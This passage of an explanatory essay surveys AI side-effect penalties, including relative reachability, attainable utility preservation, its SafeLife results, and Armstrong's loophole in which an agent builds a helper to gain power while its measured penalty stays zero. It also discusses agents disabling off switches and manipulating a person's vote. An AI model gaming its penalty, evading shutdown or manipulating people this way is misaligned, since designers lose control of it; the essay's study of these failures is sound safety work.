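The penalty is much larger for breaking the vase than for moving it, as most people would want, and the designer didn't have to specify what a vase is worth. But the size of the penalty depends on the list of states, which the designer must supply. Suppose the list distinguishes 1,000 arrangements of the shards, and the robot can sweep them from any arrangement into any other. There are now 1,002 states, and breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach. At γ = 1, the deviation falls from 0.67 to 0.002.

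A larger λ could make up for this if all other deviations shrank in proportion, but they may not. Suppose the room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a paper napkin, which is either clean and folded in one of nine ways or permanently stained. Together they have 20 states. Breaking the vase puts 10 of them out of reach, a deviation of 0.5. Staining the napkin puts 18 out of reach, a deviation of 0.9. A robot that has to do one or the other will break the vase at any λ above zero. If the designer had listed only one clean state for the napkin, the two deviations would have been equal.

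At the plant, relative reachability would do better than mass if the list of states included the fish downstream. Once the residue had killed them, the agent could no longer reach any state in which they were alive. If the list recorded only the tonnes in the waste tank, the death of the fish would not affect the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues note that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest weighting each state using human feedback. They also suggest using a set of representative states, because comparing all pairs is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld. Either change could rank the vase above the napkin again, but somebody would have to judge which states matter or which are representative. The original formula also involves a judgement, because when every state has equal weight, an object counts for more if the designer describes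 it in finer detail.

Alex Turner, who developed AUP, gives a more extreme example with two actions. One rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach, and the other ruins the Earth, apart from what we need to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum deviation, because every state with the shell in its old position is now out of reach. Turner thinks impact should instead depend on how well an agent can pursue its goals, which the rotation hardly affects. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, thought that relative reachability could gain a similar advantage by describing states only through selected features of the world, though someone would have to select them.

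### Air molecules and poison gas

A full description of a real room would include the position of every air molecule. A robot that walks across the room stirs the air and can't put the molecules back. If we count states exactly, the robot loses access to almost all the states it could have reached by standing still, whether or not it breaks the vase. Krakovna put this problem first when she ranked her concerns about impact measures in 2019. She expected heat, air currents and other things nobody cares about to dominate any measure that ignored human values, including one built from random goals.

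If the robot cannot perceive air molecules, rooms that differ only in their molecules look the same to it and count as one state. But a room full of poison gas may then look the same as a safe one. Krakovna gave this as a reason not to limit an agent's senses to human ones, since people can't always detect gas either. The mass of waste at the plant is a similarly coarse description, because it counts a tonne of oxygen the same as a tonne of poison.

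Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. If people prefer green vases to red ones, it has to include colour, but it can leave out the positions of the molecules in the vase. The rule is sensible, but a designer has to know what people care about before applying it. Krakovna also recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss matters if it is special water that somebody needed. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but it shows why the physical size of a splash is a poor measure of its importance.

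Armstrong and Levinstein had also recommended coarse descriptions. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop. The agent can work with broad groups of customers and doesn't need to model each one. They see two limits. Small disturbances can grow until they show up even in a coarse description, for example as different weather. An advanced system might also do better if it could change how it represents the world, but then designers would no longer control how coarse the description is.

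Krakovna hoped that an agent would learn useful descriptions through its work. A household assistant that handles objects all day might develop internal representations of vases and dishes, and designers could define the penalty over those. She had not tried this and didn't know how practical it would be. Because people chose the assistant's tasks, the representations would reflect human concerns, but they could also lack anything those tasks never involved, such as air quality.

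### Butterfly effects

Coarse descriptions still include effects that start small and end up large. If someone takes a different route to work, they may delay a stranger by a few seconds, and years later different people may exist as a result. Even a description that includes only people will then differ, so no action has a low impact by this standard.

People usually hold each other responsible only for effects that they could easily have predicted. A penalty could follow the same rule, but a capable agent can predict more than we can. In his AXRP interview with Krakovna, Daniel Filan contrasted a butterfly whose wingbeat changes next year's weather with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. If the penalty ignores all effects that people couldn't easily predict, the agent can use them to pursue its goals without being penalized. In one example from the interview, Charlie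 wants biscuits for breakfast, but the agent gives him apricots because it has worked out that this will change his vote. Counting all such effects, however, would make even an ordinary breakfast count as high-impact.

Lindner and colleagues argue that the incentive to do nothing gets stronger as the agent's predictions improve, because it can foresee more of the changes any action will cause. Designers could limit the agent's ability to model distant consequences, but it needs that ability to avoid doing damage. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A heavy penalty for firing a weapon hardly interferes with normal work, even if it exaggerates the effects, whereas a heavy penalty for moving stops the agent from doing anything. When the agent has to move, the measure still has to distinguish ordinary changes in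 the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues say we care less about the ordinary changes, which is a value judgement, though an uncontroversial one.

On AXRP, Krakovna leaned towards discouraging even beneficial butterfly effects, because people cannot understand an agent that works through them. An agent with an incentive to act in ways that people can follow would have less reason to serve apricots to influence an election. She didn't know whether this would work, and said that researchers still lacked a good definition of butterfly effects.

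She was less worried about another result of chaos: every action, including doing nothing, permanently rules out some exact future. An agent can't keep exact states reachable in such a world, but it can keep broader options open. Breaking a vase makes it harder to have an intact vase, wherever the air molecules end up. This approach also depends on choosing options that cover things people care about.

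### Objective, safe and useful

Shah described the general difficulty as a conflict between three requirements for an impact measure. It should be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophic plan), and useful (the agent can still do worthwhile work). Shah thought it very hard, and maybe impossible, to meet all three.

A penalty can easily be objective and safe. If an agent can gain at most 1 point and loses 2 points for any departure from doing nothing, it does nothing. Shah used this example to criticise Turner's list of requirements for impact measures, because the absurd penalty met most of them. For the agent to be useful, the penalty has to allow some actions while still preventing catastrophes, and Shah doubted that anyone could design such a penalty without knowing what people value. He imagined a world in which people cared enormously about being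 the best at games. In that world, AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go players, would have been a catastrophe, although its physical effects were tiny.

Turner answered that people's actual goals are not like that. A low-impact agent could win at Go and leave people able to switch it off and so win again. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many goals, while harmless events do not, so a measure could detect the difference without knowing which goals people have. Shah accepted that the Go example was extreme. But Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, pointed out that people may have goals that a single event can ruin, such as never causing extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people's basic preferences take this form.

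Turner also asked critics to describe a terrible outcome that has a low objective impact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether impact separates good outcomes from terrible ones. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people could no longer steer it, and he wanted other AI systems to help people manage. Those helpful systems would need to have a large impact too, perhaps as large as that of the harmful ones. Turner replied that a limit on each agent's impact could at least slow the change down.

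Shah had looked for cases in which Turner's proposal failed and had found nothing conclusive, but he did not think a lack of counterexamples was enough. He wanted an argument that covered all cases. He held his own claim to a similar standard, saying that he believed it but had certainly not proved it or given an argument strong enough that everyone should accept it. Turner urged caution about such beliefs because people had already declared several problems with impact measures unsolvable and then seen progress on them.

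One of their exchanges shows how values can enter a measure unnoticed. In Turner's proposal, an action counts as high-impact if it changes how likely people are to switch the agent off, since an agent that is off can't pursue any goal. This gives the agent a reason to avoid actions people would object to. Shah liked this, but said that the more the method relied on it for safety, the less objective the measure was. Turner replied that nobody had to teach the agent any values. Both points seem right. At the chemical plant, the designer wouldn't need to list the toxic substances if the neighbours were sure to shut the plant down over the residue. But the protection would come from the neighbours' values, and it would fail if the system expected them never to find out.

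In July 2020, Turner added a note to his list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. The note referred readers to a later series of essays but did not concede Shah's claim. In his later work, Turner treats impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want, so the same event can have a large impact on one person and none on another. A designer may still be able to approximate impact without knowing exactly what people want. Krakovna's view was closer to Shah's. She said on AXRP in 2021 that a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible.

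### Value learning, and whether a penalty is easier

Filan objected in 2019 that if an impact measure needs human values anyway, designers could perhaps do without it. Any computer that does important work gives off heat, which eventually changes the weather, when people meet and which children they have. To tell the important differences from the rest, the measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge how good the world is. Filan suspected that this would take about as much human input as value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices or feedback. Designers who had collected that input could use value learning directly. He called this more an impression than a belief.

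Krakovna replied in the same debate that being value-agnostic is not very important in itself, because a penalty only has to be easier to design than a full account of human values. She pointed to Shah's method of learning preferences from the state people have left the world in, which needs no further human input. Designers could also choose a broad sample of things people care about and rely on the agent to generalise from it. By 2021 she was less sure that designing a penalty would be easier than value learning, but she told AXRP that a separate penalty might also make the whole reward easier to understand, because people could inspect the part meant to keep the agent's impact low.

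The plant example gives some support to Krakovna's reply. A penalty on harmful waste needs a list of substances and a rough idea of how bad each one is. It doesn't have to cover what the product is for, who should get it or how many people the plant should employ. Turner had argued that a reliable measure of how good or bad each change is would solve the whole alignment problem, because an agent that minimised the badness would do what people want. That is true of a complete measure, but a list of toxic substances is far from complete, and an agent that only minimised toxic waste would leave the plant idle.

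A penalty saves less work when nobody knows in advance what the agent might affect. Factory regulators have lists of toxic substances because people have run factories for a long time and recorded the damage. A general-purpose agent could affect almost anything, and the more effects its penalty has to cover, the closer Filan's objection comes to being right.

Turner had another reason for wanting a value-free measure. If designers use the same kind of value learning for the penalty and the objective, whatever goes wrong in one may also go wrong in the other. A value-free measure would at least avoid that shared point of failure, but if Shah and Krakovna are right, it will either miss some catastrophes or stop the agent from doing useful work.

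### When the weights are wrong

Relative reachability and AUP both fit a general form that Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, such as reaching a particular state or achieving a particular goal. Vₓ is how much of that value the agent can obtain from a state, wₓ is a weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can use the value functions to express how good or bad each side effect is. But these functions have to be right across all possible states, so they are "again prone to reward misspecification".

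A simpler weighting would fix the penalty at the plant. If the designer multiplies each tonne of residue by 5 and each tonne of oxygen by 0, the residue reaction scores 10 − 10λ and the oxygen reaction scores 9 at every λ. The system chooses oxygen at any λ above 0.1, and no value of λ leaves the plant idle. The designer no longer needs to find a narrow range of λ, because the weights reflect how much each kind of waste matters, which mass alone did not.

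But that knowledge can be wrong. The table keeps the two reactions as they were and changes only the weights.

| Weight per tonne of residue | Weight per tonne of oxygen | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Oxygen reaction if λ is above 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | Oxygen reaction only if λ is above 10 |
| 0 | 0 | Residue reaction at every λ |
| 5 | 2 | Residue reaction if λ is below 1, otherwise idle |

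A much larger λ can make up for underestimating the danger of the residue, but no λ can help if the designer thinks the residue is harmless and gives it a weight of zero. In the last row, the weight for the residue is correct, but a mistaken penalty on oxygen brings back the original failure because the oxygen reaction releases three times as much waste.

Designers make the same kinds of mistakes in objectives. They forget things, misjudge how much things matter, or rely on feedback from people who cannot see the harm. Learning the weights from the neighbours' complaints would not help if the residue had no smell and took twenty years to make anyone ill. A designer who believes the residue is harmless will see no reason to include it in either the penalty or the objective.

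A flawed penalty can also make people less careful. When asked on AXRP how her research might do harm, Krakovna said that designers might see an impact measure work in practice and leave out other safeguards. The agent might then game the measure or reach a case the measure does not cover.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using the penalty to decide when to ask for help, so that the agent consults the designer when the measured impact is high instead of just losing points. The designer could then judge cases as they arise instead of rating every substance in advance. But the measure still determines which cases reach the designer. If the plant's system had to ask before releasing more than 4 tonnes of waste an hour, it would ask about the oxygen but release the toxic residue without asking.

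## Attainable utility preservation, its success in SafeLife and its loophole

Turner's own candidate for a value-free measure is attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalizes an agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Designers can generate these goals at random, so nobody has to decide in advance what matters. In 2020, AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife, a complicated video game. That year, Stuart Armstrong described how a more capable agent could escape the penalty by building a helper.

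### The penalty, goal by goal

Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how well an agent could pursue a goal, called the Q-value. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, discounted by γ, that an agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and afterwards does whatever is best for that goal. Turner and colleagues add up, over all the auxiliary goals, how far the Q-value of an action lies from the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅:

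PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the specified objective. The agent doesn't work towards the auxiliary goals. It only needs an estimate of how well it could.

The vase from the relative reachability example can be on the table, on the shelf or in pieces. It is now on the table, and the robot cannot mend it if it breaks. Suppose we randomly generate three auxiliary goals, each of which assigns a reward per step to each state of the vase. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of r on every step forever is worth 10r. For simplicity, the Q-values below count rewards starting from the state that the action leads to.

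| Auxiliary goal | Points per step (table / shelf / broken) | Q if the robot does nothing | Q if it moves the vase to the shelf | Q if it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| PENALTY | | 0 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| PENALTY / SCALE | | 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

For the first goal, moving the vase to the shelf earns 0.2 points for one step. The robot can then put it back on the table, so the Q-value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. Breaking the vase earns 0.1 points per step forever, so the Q-value is 1. Adding up the differences for all three goals and dividing by the scale of 23.3 gives 0.50 for breaking the vase, about seven times the figure for moving it.

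The third goal gives the most points for a broken vase, but it hardly weakens the protection. Its Q-value rises only from 6.8 to 7.0 when the robot breaks the vase, because a robot with a whole vase can always break it later. The first two goals favour a whole vase, which the robot can never restore after breaking it. A penalty based on random goals therefore discourages breakage even though nobody decided that vases are worth keeping.

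*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a general version of this. Suppose the agent can reliably get from one state to another and back, and the longer trip takes k steps. If a goal gives between 0 and 1 points per step, its value in the two states can differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the paper's discount factor, γ = 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 8.8 for one that takes ten, and about 33 for one that nobody can undo.

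Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by a hundred. It also makes λ easier to interpret. In Turner and colleagues' small gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run. The agent can then pursue nothing further, so every auxiliary Q-value falls to zero and the scaled penalty is 1. The agent gains 1 − λ by finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

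### Why gains also lose points

People would not normally mind an agent becoming better at what they want, but Turner and colleagues also want the designers to be able to correct it. Suppose a factory robot has the wrong objective and the designers are about to switch it off. As in the off-switch gridworld, a penalty on losses alone would not stop the robot from hiding, because hiding raises its auxiliary Q-values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on absolute differences gives hiding a large penalty. The robot has no reason to switch itself off early either, because that would also change its abilities compared with doing nothing.

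The same reasoning applies to money, computers and control over other people's equipment, which all help with nearly any goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds that absolute differences reduce the incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The drawback is that the formula also penalizes harmless gains. A robot that clears a fallen shelf from a corridor can pursue most goals better afterwards, and the formula does not distinguish this from disabling an off switch.

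### Thirty random goals in small worlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. They normally used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent behaved as well as possible in all five worlds.

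Far fewer goals would have been enough, and in the crate world five were. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, designers would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues conclude that these abilities are correlated, as they are in everyday life, where going on a hike makes it harder to reach the airport quickly.

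They also changed one design choice at a time. The starting-state baseline, the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone led to the same kinds of mistakes as in the sushi, vase and off-switch gridworlds. All these versions used random goals, so the differences came from the parts people had designed.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), with billions of states where the gridworlds had dozens. They wrote that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife the following year.

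SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. The number of live neighbours determines whether a cell comes to life, dies or stays as it is, and simple patterns can develop in chaotic ways. On each step, the SafeLife agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a cell next to it. Cells in the eight squares around the agent neither come to life nor die, so it can ruin a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

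The agent earns points for keeping grey cells in marked areas in some tasks, and for removing red cells in another. The levels also contain green patterns, which the objective ignores. The researchers assume that people want to keep those patterns, so leaving them out is a deliberate misspecification. They score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages the arrangement over further steps to give disturbed patterns time to settle.

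Thirty random numbers per state would not work with billions of states, because the agent could never learn the Q-values. Turner and colleagues (2020) used one auxiliary goal and produced it in stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. The researchers trained an autoencoder on those images. This is a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and theirs had to squeeze each image into a single number.
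3. That number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could push it from any situation.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the actual task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number should represent. The formula was simpler than the 2019 one because it averaged over the auxiliary goals and did not divide by the scale. It also compared acting with waiting for one step and used no rollouts, although the version without them had failed the off-switch test.

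The main comparison was with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty. Another agent used DQN, an older algorithm, also without a penalty. A third lost points for every cell that differed from the start of the level, so its penalty combined a starting-state baseline with a plain count of changes. The last variant replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the image. The table gives AUP's side effects as a share of the PPO agent's.

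| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

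AUP did worst on side effects when the task was to remove red cells, where it avoided only a quarter of the damage. It did worst on reward in the levels with more green patterns, where its runs averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

The penalty on changed cells worked well or badly depending on the task. In three of the tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it. A count of changed cells is therefore close to the side-effect score itself, and this crude penalty protected green patterns well. In the fourth task, yellow cells appear by chance and the agent loses points for them, as it did for the customer's meal in the sushi restaurant. The agent wandered erratically and achieved almost nothing. AUP had less trouble because it compared each action with waiting one step in the same changing world. It also penalized the agent only slightly for moving crates, since the agent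 could move them back.

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. AUP was a counterexample in two of the four tasks. Its agents learned the easy task faster than PPO once the penalty started. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty gave the agents useful hints, but they could not say why a randomly generated goal would help.

These results warrant some caution. The researchers tuned their settings only on the easy task, where AUP also did best. When they ran the same settings on newly generated levels of that task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 28%. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels. In a separate test with a new level in every run, AUP still had fewer side effects than PPO, although its side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

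AUP worked well with one auxiliary goal but poorly with four or eight, although extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. If abilities are correlated across goals, that explains why one goal can be enough, but not why more goals should hurt, and Turner and colleagues left the question open. The results for the version with the random weighted sum are also hard to interpret. It reduced side effects only slightly in three tasks. In the levels with yellow cells, it cut them by 48% and matched AUP's reward, yet in the same paragraph Turner and colleagues describe its performance there as extremely poor.

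### What people still chose

SafeLife is a fairly direct test of whether a penalty has the same flaw as the objective. The objective omitted the green cells. A designer who forgot them in the objective could easily have forgotten them in a handwritten penalty too, but AUP's penalty is based on a random goal, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of which cells matter. AUP reduced the damage in every task, so its penalty did not fully share the objective's omission.

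People still made other choices, and each could reintroduce a shared error. One is the choice of do-nothing action. Waiting does no damage in SafeLife, but in a moving car it can cause a crash, and a penalty that compares actions with waiting would miss that damage. Turner and colleagues (2020) note that some environments have no do-nothing action.

Attainable utility preservation also depends on the information that the agent receives. In SafeLife, the autoencoder worked from shrunken images that recorded only brightness. If green cells had been exactly as bright as the empty floor, the auxiliary reward could not have depended on them directly. A factory robot whose cameras don't register gas would have the same problem. If its designers also use those cameras to judge the factory, they may leave the gas out of the objective for the same reason.

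The designers also set λ. At a final value of 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. Someone who lowers λ until the agent does useful work also has to check for damage, and will look for the kinds they already have in mind.

The side-effect score has this limit too, because it covers only green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley knew what the objective omitted when they designed the test. SafeLife therefore shows that AUP can protect something the objective omits, but not what happens to things that nobody thought to score. *SafeLife 1.0* subtracted a measured side-effect penalty from the reward during training, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* trained a separate safety agent on that signal. The AUP agents never received it, so their result is more informative about forgotten features than the results of those two papers.

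### The helper

In SafeLife, only the agent acts on the level, so if it keeps its abilities, people can still use it to do whatever they want. In a world with other actors, the agent's measured abilities are a proxy for its power over them. Armstrong found a way for that power to change without a matching change in the measured abilities.

His forum post *Appendix* describes a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a reward once any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To prevent this, the designers use a single auxiliary goal of reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to.

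Suppose γ is 0.9 and the red button is worth 1 point. A robot that is two moves from a teleporter needs three turns to reach the red button, so its ability is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it is one move closer, its ability is 0.81. With a large λ, the robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far the penalty works. If the walk takes 40 turns, the blue button is worth 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015 points.

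The robot also has parts from which it can build a second robot.

| Turns | What the robot does | Why it loses no points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Assembles a helper without legs | The robot is still two moves from a teleporter, and going there itself is still the best way to the red button |
| 4 | Programs the helper to stay out of the way if the robot heads for a teleporter, and otherwise to get the blue button pressed | The robot's route to the red button is as long as before, so its ability is still 0.729 |
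| 5 | Attaches the legs and switches the helper on | If the robot went for the red button now, the helper would not interfere |
| 6–8 | Stands still while the helper walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button | The stepwise baseline compares doing nothing with doing nothing |

The blue button is now worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43 points, almost thirty times as much as before. The penalty was zero throughout, even though the world now contains a robot that can go anywhere. In Armstrong's set-up, the agent gains by building the helper whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than the construction.

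This is mainly a causal Goodhart effect. An agent's own abilities usually indicate its power because it has to use them to get things done. The robot breaks that connection by moving the power into another machine. The household robot likewise broke the connection between the camera's view and the state of the room when it propped up the shards. The effect is also partly extremal, since the measure works for ordinary plans but fails for this unusual one. It is not really adversarial, because the helper has no aims apart from those the robot gave it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a related danger, that an agent might create intelligent subsystems which don't share its goals. Armstrong's helper shares the robot's goal completely, and it is the designers who lose control.

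### Attempts to include the helper in the penalty

Rollouts close part of the gap, and how much they close depends on the policy the robot follows in the simulation. If that policy differs from what the robot will really do, the robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's abilities only while the robot follows the simulated policy. The helper is then harmless in every simulation but unrestricted in reality. This trick fails if the simulated and real robots both do nothing, because the helper cannot tell them apart. The discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that rollouts then work like an inaction baseline that starts when the robot creates the helper. The helper may still have the power to increase the auxiliary rewards, even if it does not use it.

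In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020), Armstrong works through the inaction baseline. In one layout, the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The robot can't take that route, because being near the red button would make the robot more able to press it. A helper can take it, because the penalty depends only on the robot's own distance from the red button.

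Limits on losing abilities hold up better with this baseline. If the robot gives its only legs to an independent helper, it is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. To avoid the penalty, it would have to keep the helper obedient. Armstrong concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. He therefore thinks the loophole undermines AUP, which aims to limit power, more than relative reachability, which aims to keep options open. When a penalty counts both gains and losses, the agent has to satisfy both limits, and he expects a capable one to do so. He compares it to a person who must not hold much cash but must always be able to get some, and who carries a bank card.

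The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as well, but designers would then have to define a helper. Armstrong imagines that the robot starts a boulder rolling past the red button towards the blue one. We can't sensibly ask how well the boulder could pursue the red button if it decided to. A program fixes a machine's path much as momentum fixes the boulder's, and Armstrong sees no clear line between the two.

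Someone suggested an auxiliary goal whose value would change whenever the agent created a helper. Armstrong, in his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this again requires a general way of identifying helpers, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty for building a helper would have to exceed the total penalty the agent expects to incur without one, because a helper can reduce the agent's penalties to zero for the rest of the run.

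The robot can also exploit the loophole without a second machine. AUP depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own future actions. If the robot in the corridor could lock its steering so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to press it. Armstrong regards the helper as only the clearest example of this problem.

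In a reply to *Appendix*, Turner called this loophole the main open challenge in impact measurement. Another reply pointed out that Armstrong had implicitly enlarged the set of available actions, because his robot can write arbitrary programs and give orders. That is a fair assumption about a highly capable agent, but the SafeLife agents could only move and change neighbouring cells. When someone doubted that simple measures would work in complex environments, Turner answered that there was already evidence that they did. SafeLife supports him on that point, but the helper problem arises with more capable agents, and a harder level with the same few actions would not have revealed it.

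### Turner's revisions, and a new shared error

In one of a series of essays on impact that he finished in February 2020, Turner tried to close the loophole by proposing the specified objective itself as the only auxiliary goal. An agent usually gains power to pursue its own objective better, so he wanted to penalise increases in its ability to do so. In the corridor, the robot kept its ability to reach the red button constant while it became far more able to get the blue one pressed. It could not avoid the penalty this way if the penalty measured its ability to get the blue button pressed.

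He made three further changes. The penalty ignores the reward from the current step, so that the agent can collect points without losing them again. It counts only gains in ability. And it divides by what the agent would lose by waiting for one step:

λ · max(V(after acting) − V(after waiting), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

V is the total reward for the objective that the agent could still obtain by acting optimally. The new denominator keeps the penalty from vanishing when the agent is very capable. Such an agent can obtain nearly all the available reward from almost any situation, so its plans change V only slightly, and dividing by an equally small number compensates for this. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent disabled the switch only at λ of 0.125 or below with this version, but at any λ up to 1 with the original version without rollouts.

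Armstrong told Turner that the loophole remained. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so a finished helper still frees the agent from all later penalties. The agent can also avoid being penalised for building the helper, by controlling when it starts work. Suppose construction takes ten turns. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is ready on time, and to start work at once if it is ready a turn late. Either way, useful work begins on the twelfth turn. The formula compares only continuing to build with pausing for a turn, and both are now equally good for the objective, so building incurs no penalty. Armstrong again traced the problem to agents that can restrict their own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He didn't take the failure as strong evidence against the approach,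 because other objections that people had thought fatal had turned out to be fixable.

Krakovna objected to the revision for a different reason. An impact penalty would be unnecessary if the objective were a good approximation of what people want. Random goals have a fair chance of covering things that people care about, but the specified objective may not. She imagined an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The new penalty would not apply to the resulting pandemic unless the pandemic made the system better at designing viruses, but it would apply to reading biology textbooks.

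She also expected the revised version to do badly in SafeLife, and Turner agreed. He had designed it for extremely capable agents, whose pursuit of power he considered the greater danger. The objective in SafeLife does not mention green cells, so an agent can destroy them without becoming more able to pursue the objective, and the new penalty does not change. The original penalty could protect the green cells because its auxiliary goal had nothing to do with the objective. Turner removed one way of gaming the penalty by making the auxiliary goal the same as the objective, but this also gave the penalty the same omissions as the objective.

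Shah had similar doubts. He thought that random auxiliary goals gave a good but not unbeatable proxy for power, and that the revision mostly lost this benefit. Telling an agent to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it seemed to him close to telling it to ignore the long term. Turner defended the idea with the example of a factory manager who has to make paperclips but may not increase production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine or find a better steel supplier, and Turner granted that these were good questions.

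At the end of the series, Turner gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents were less capable than humans. He put the chance of a simple formula that prevents catastrophes at 25%. He has since added a note saying the series was wrong to treat reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He now thinks rewards shape what a system learns, but the system doesn't necessarily end up seeking them. If he is right, a trained network might never search for the plan with the highest penalised score, which is what Armstrong's robot does. But a network trained with an AUP penalty might also learn habits that keep the penalty low in training without limiting its impact elsewhere.

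Later work has tended to make AUP one safeguard among several. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a belief-based version of AUP with separate goals for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and with a limited task reward. The goals are strictly ranked, so success at a lower one can't make up for failure at a higher one. Nayebi claims a guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents, even when the system has learned each goal with some error. The guarantee applies to the whole combination, in which a helper that escaped the impact penalty would still have to get past the rules on deference and shutdown.

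## The feature nobody listed, and how objective and penalty come to share an error

AUP's random auxiliary goal helped protect the green cells in SafeLife although nobody had listed them, but many other penalties depend on a designer's list of what matters. A designer who builds a household robot may begin by choosing which features of the flat to record, such as the position of the box and the number of broken vases. The objective is then a weighted sum of those features, and the impact penalty adds up how far each one has moved from the baseline:

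R = Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(s) − λ · Σᵢ |fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(baseline)|

Here fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is its weight in the objective. If the designer didn't think of the fish tank, no feature records it. Each sum then has the same value whether the fish are alive or dead, for any choice of weights and λ.

Separate lists don't necessarily solve the problem, because the designer may test the objective and the penalty in the same imagined situations. A designer who pictures only the robot carrying a box past a vase will notice if either list omits the vase, but will probably leave a guest asleep on the sofa off both.

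### Alice, Rob and the lava

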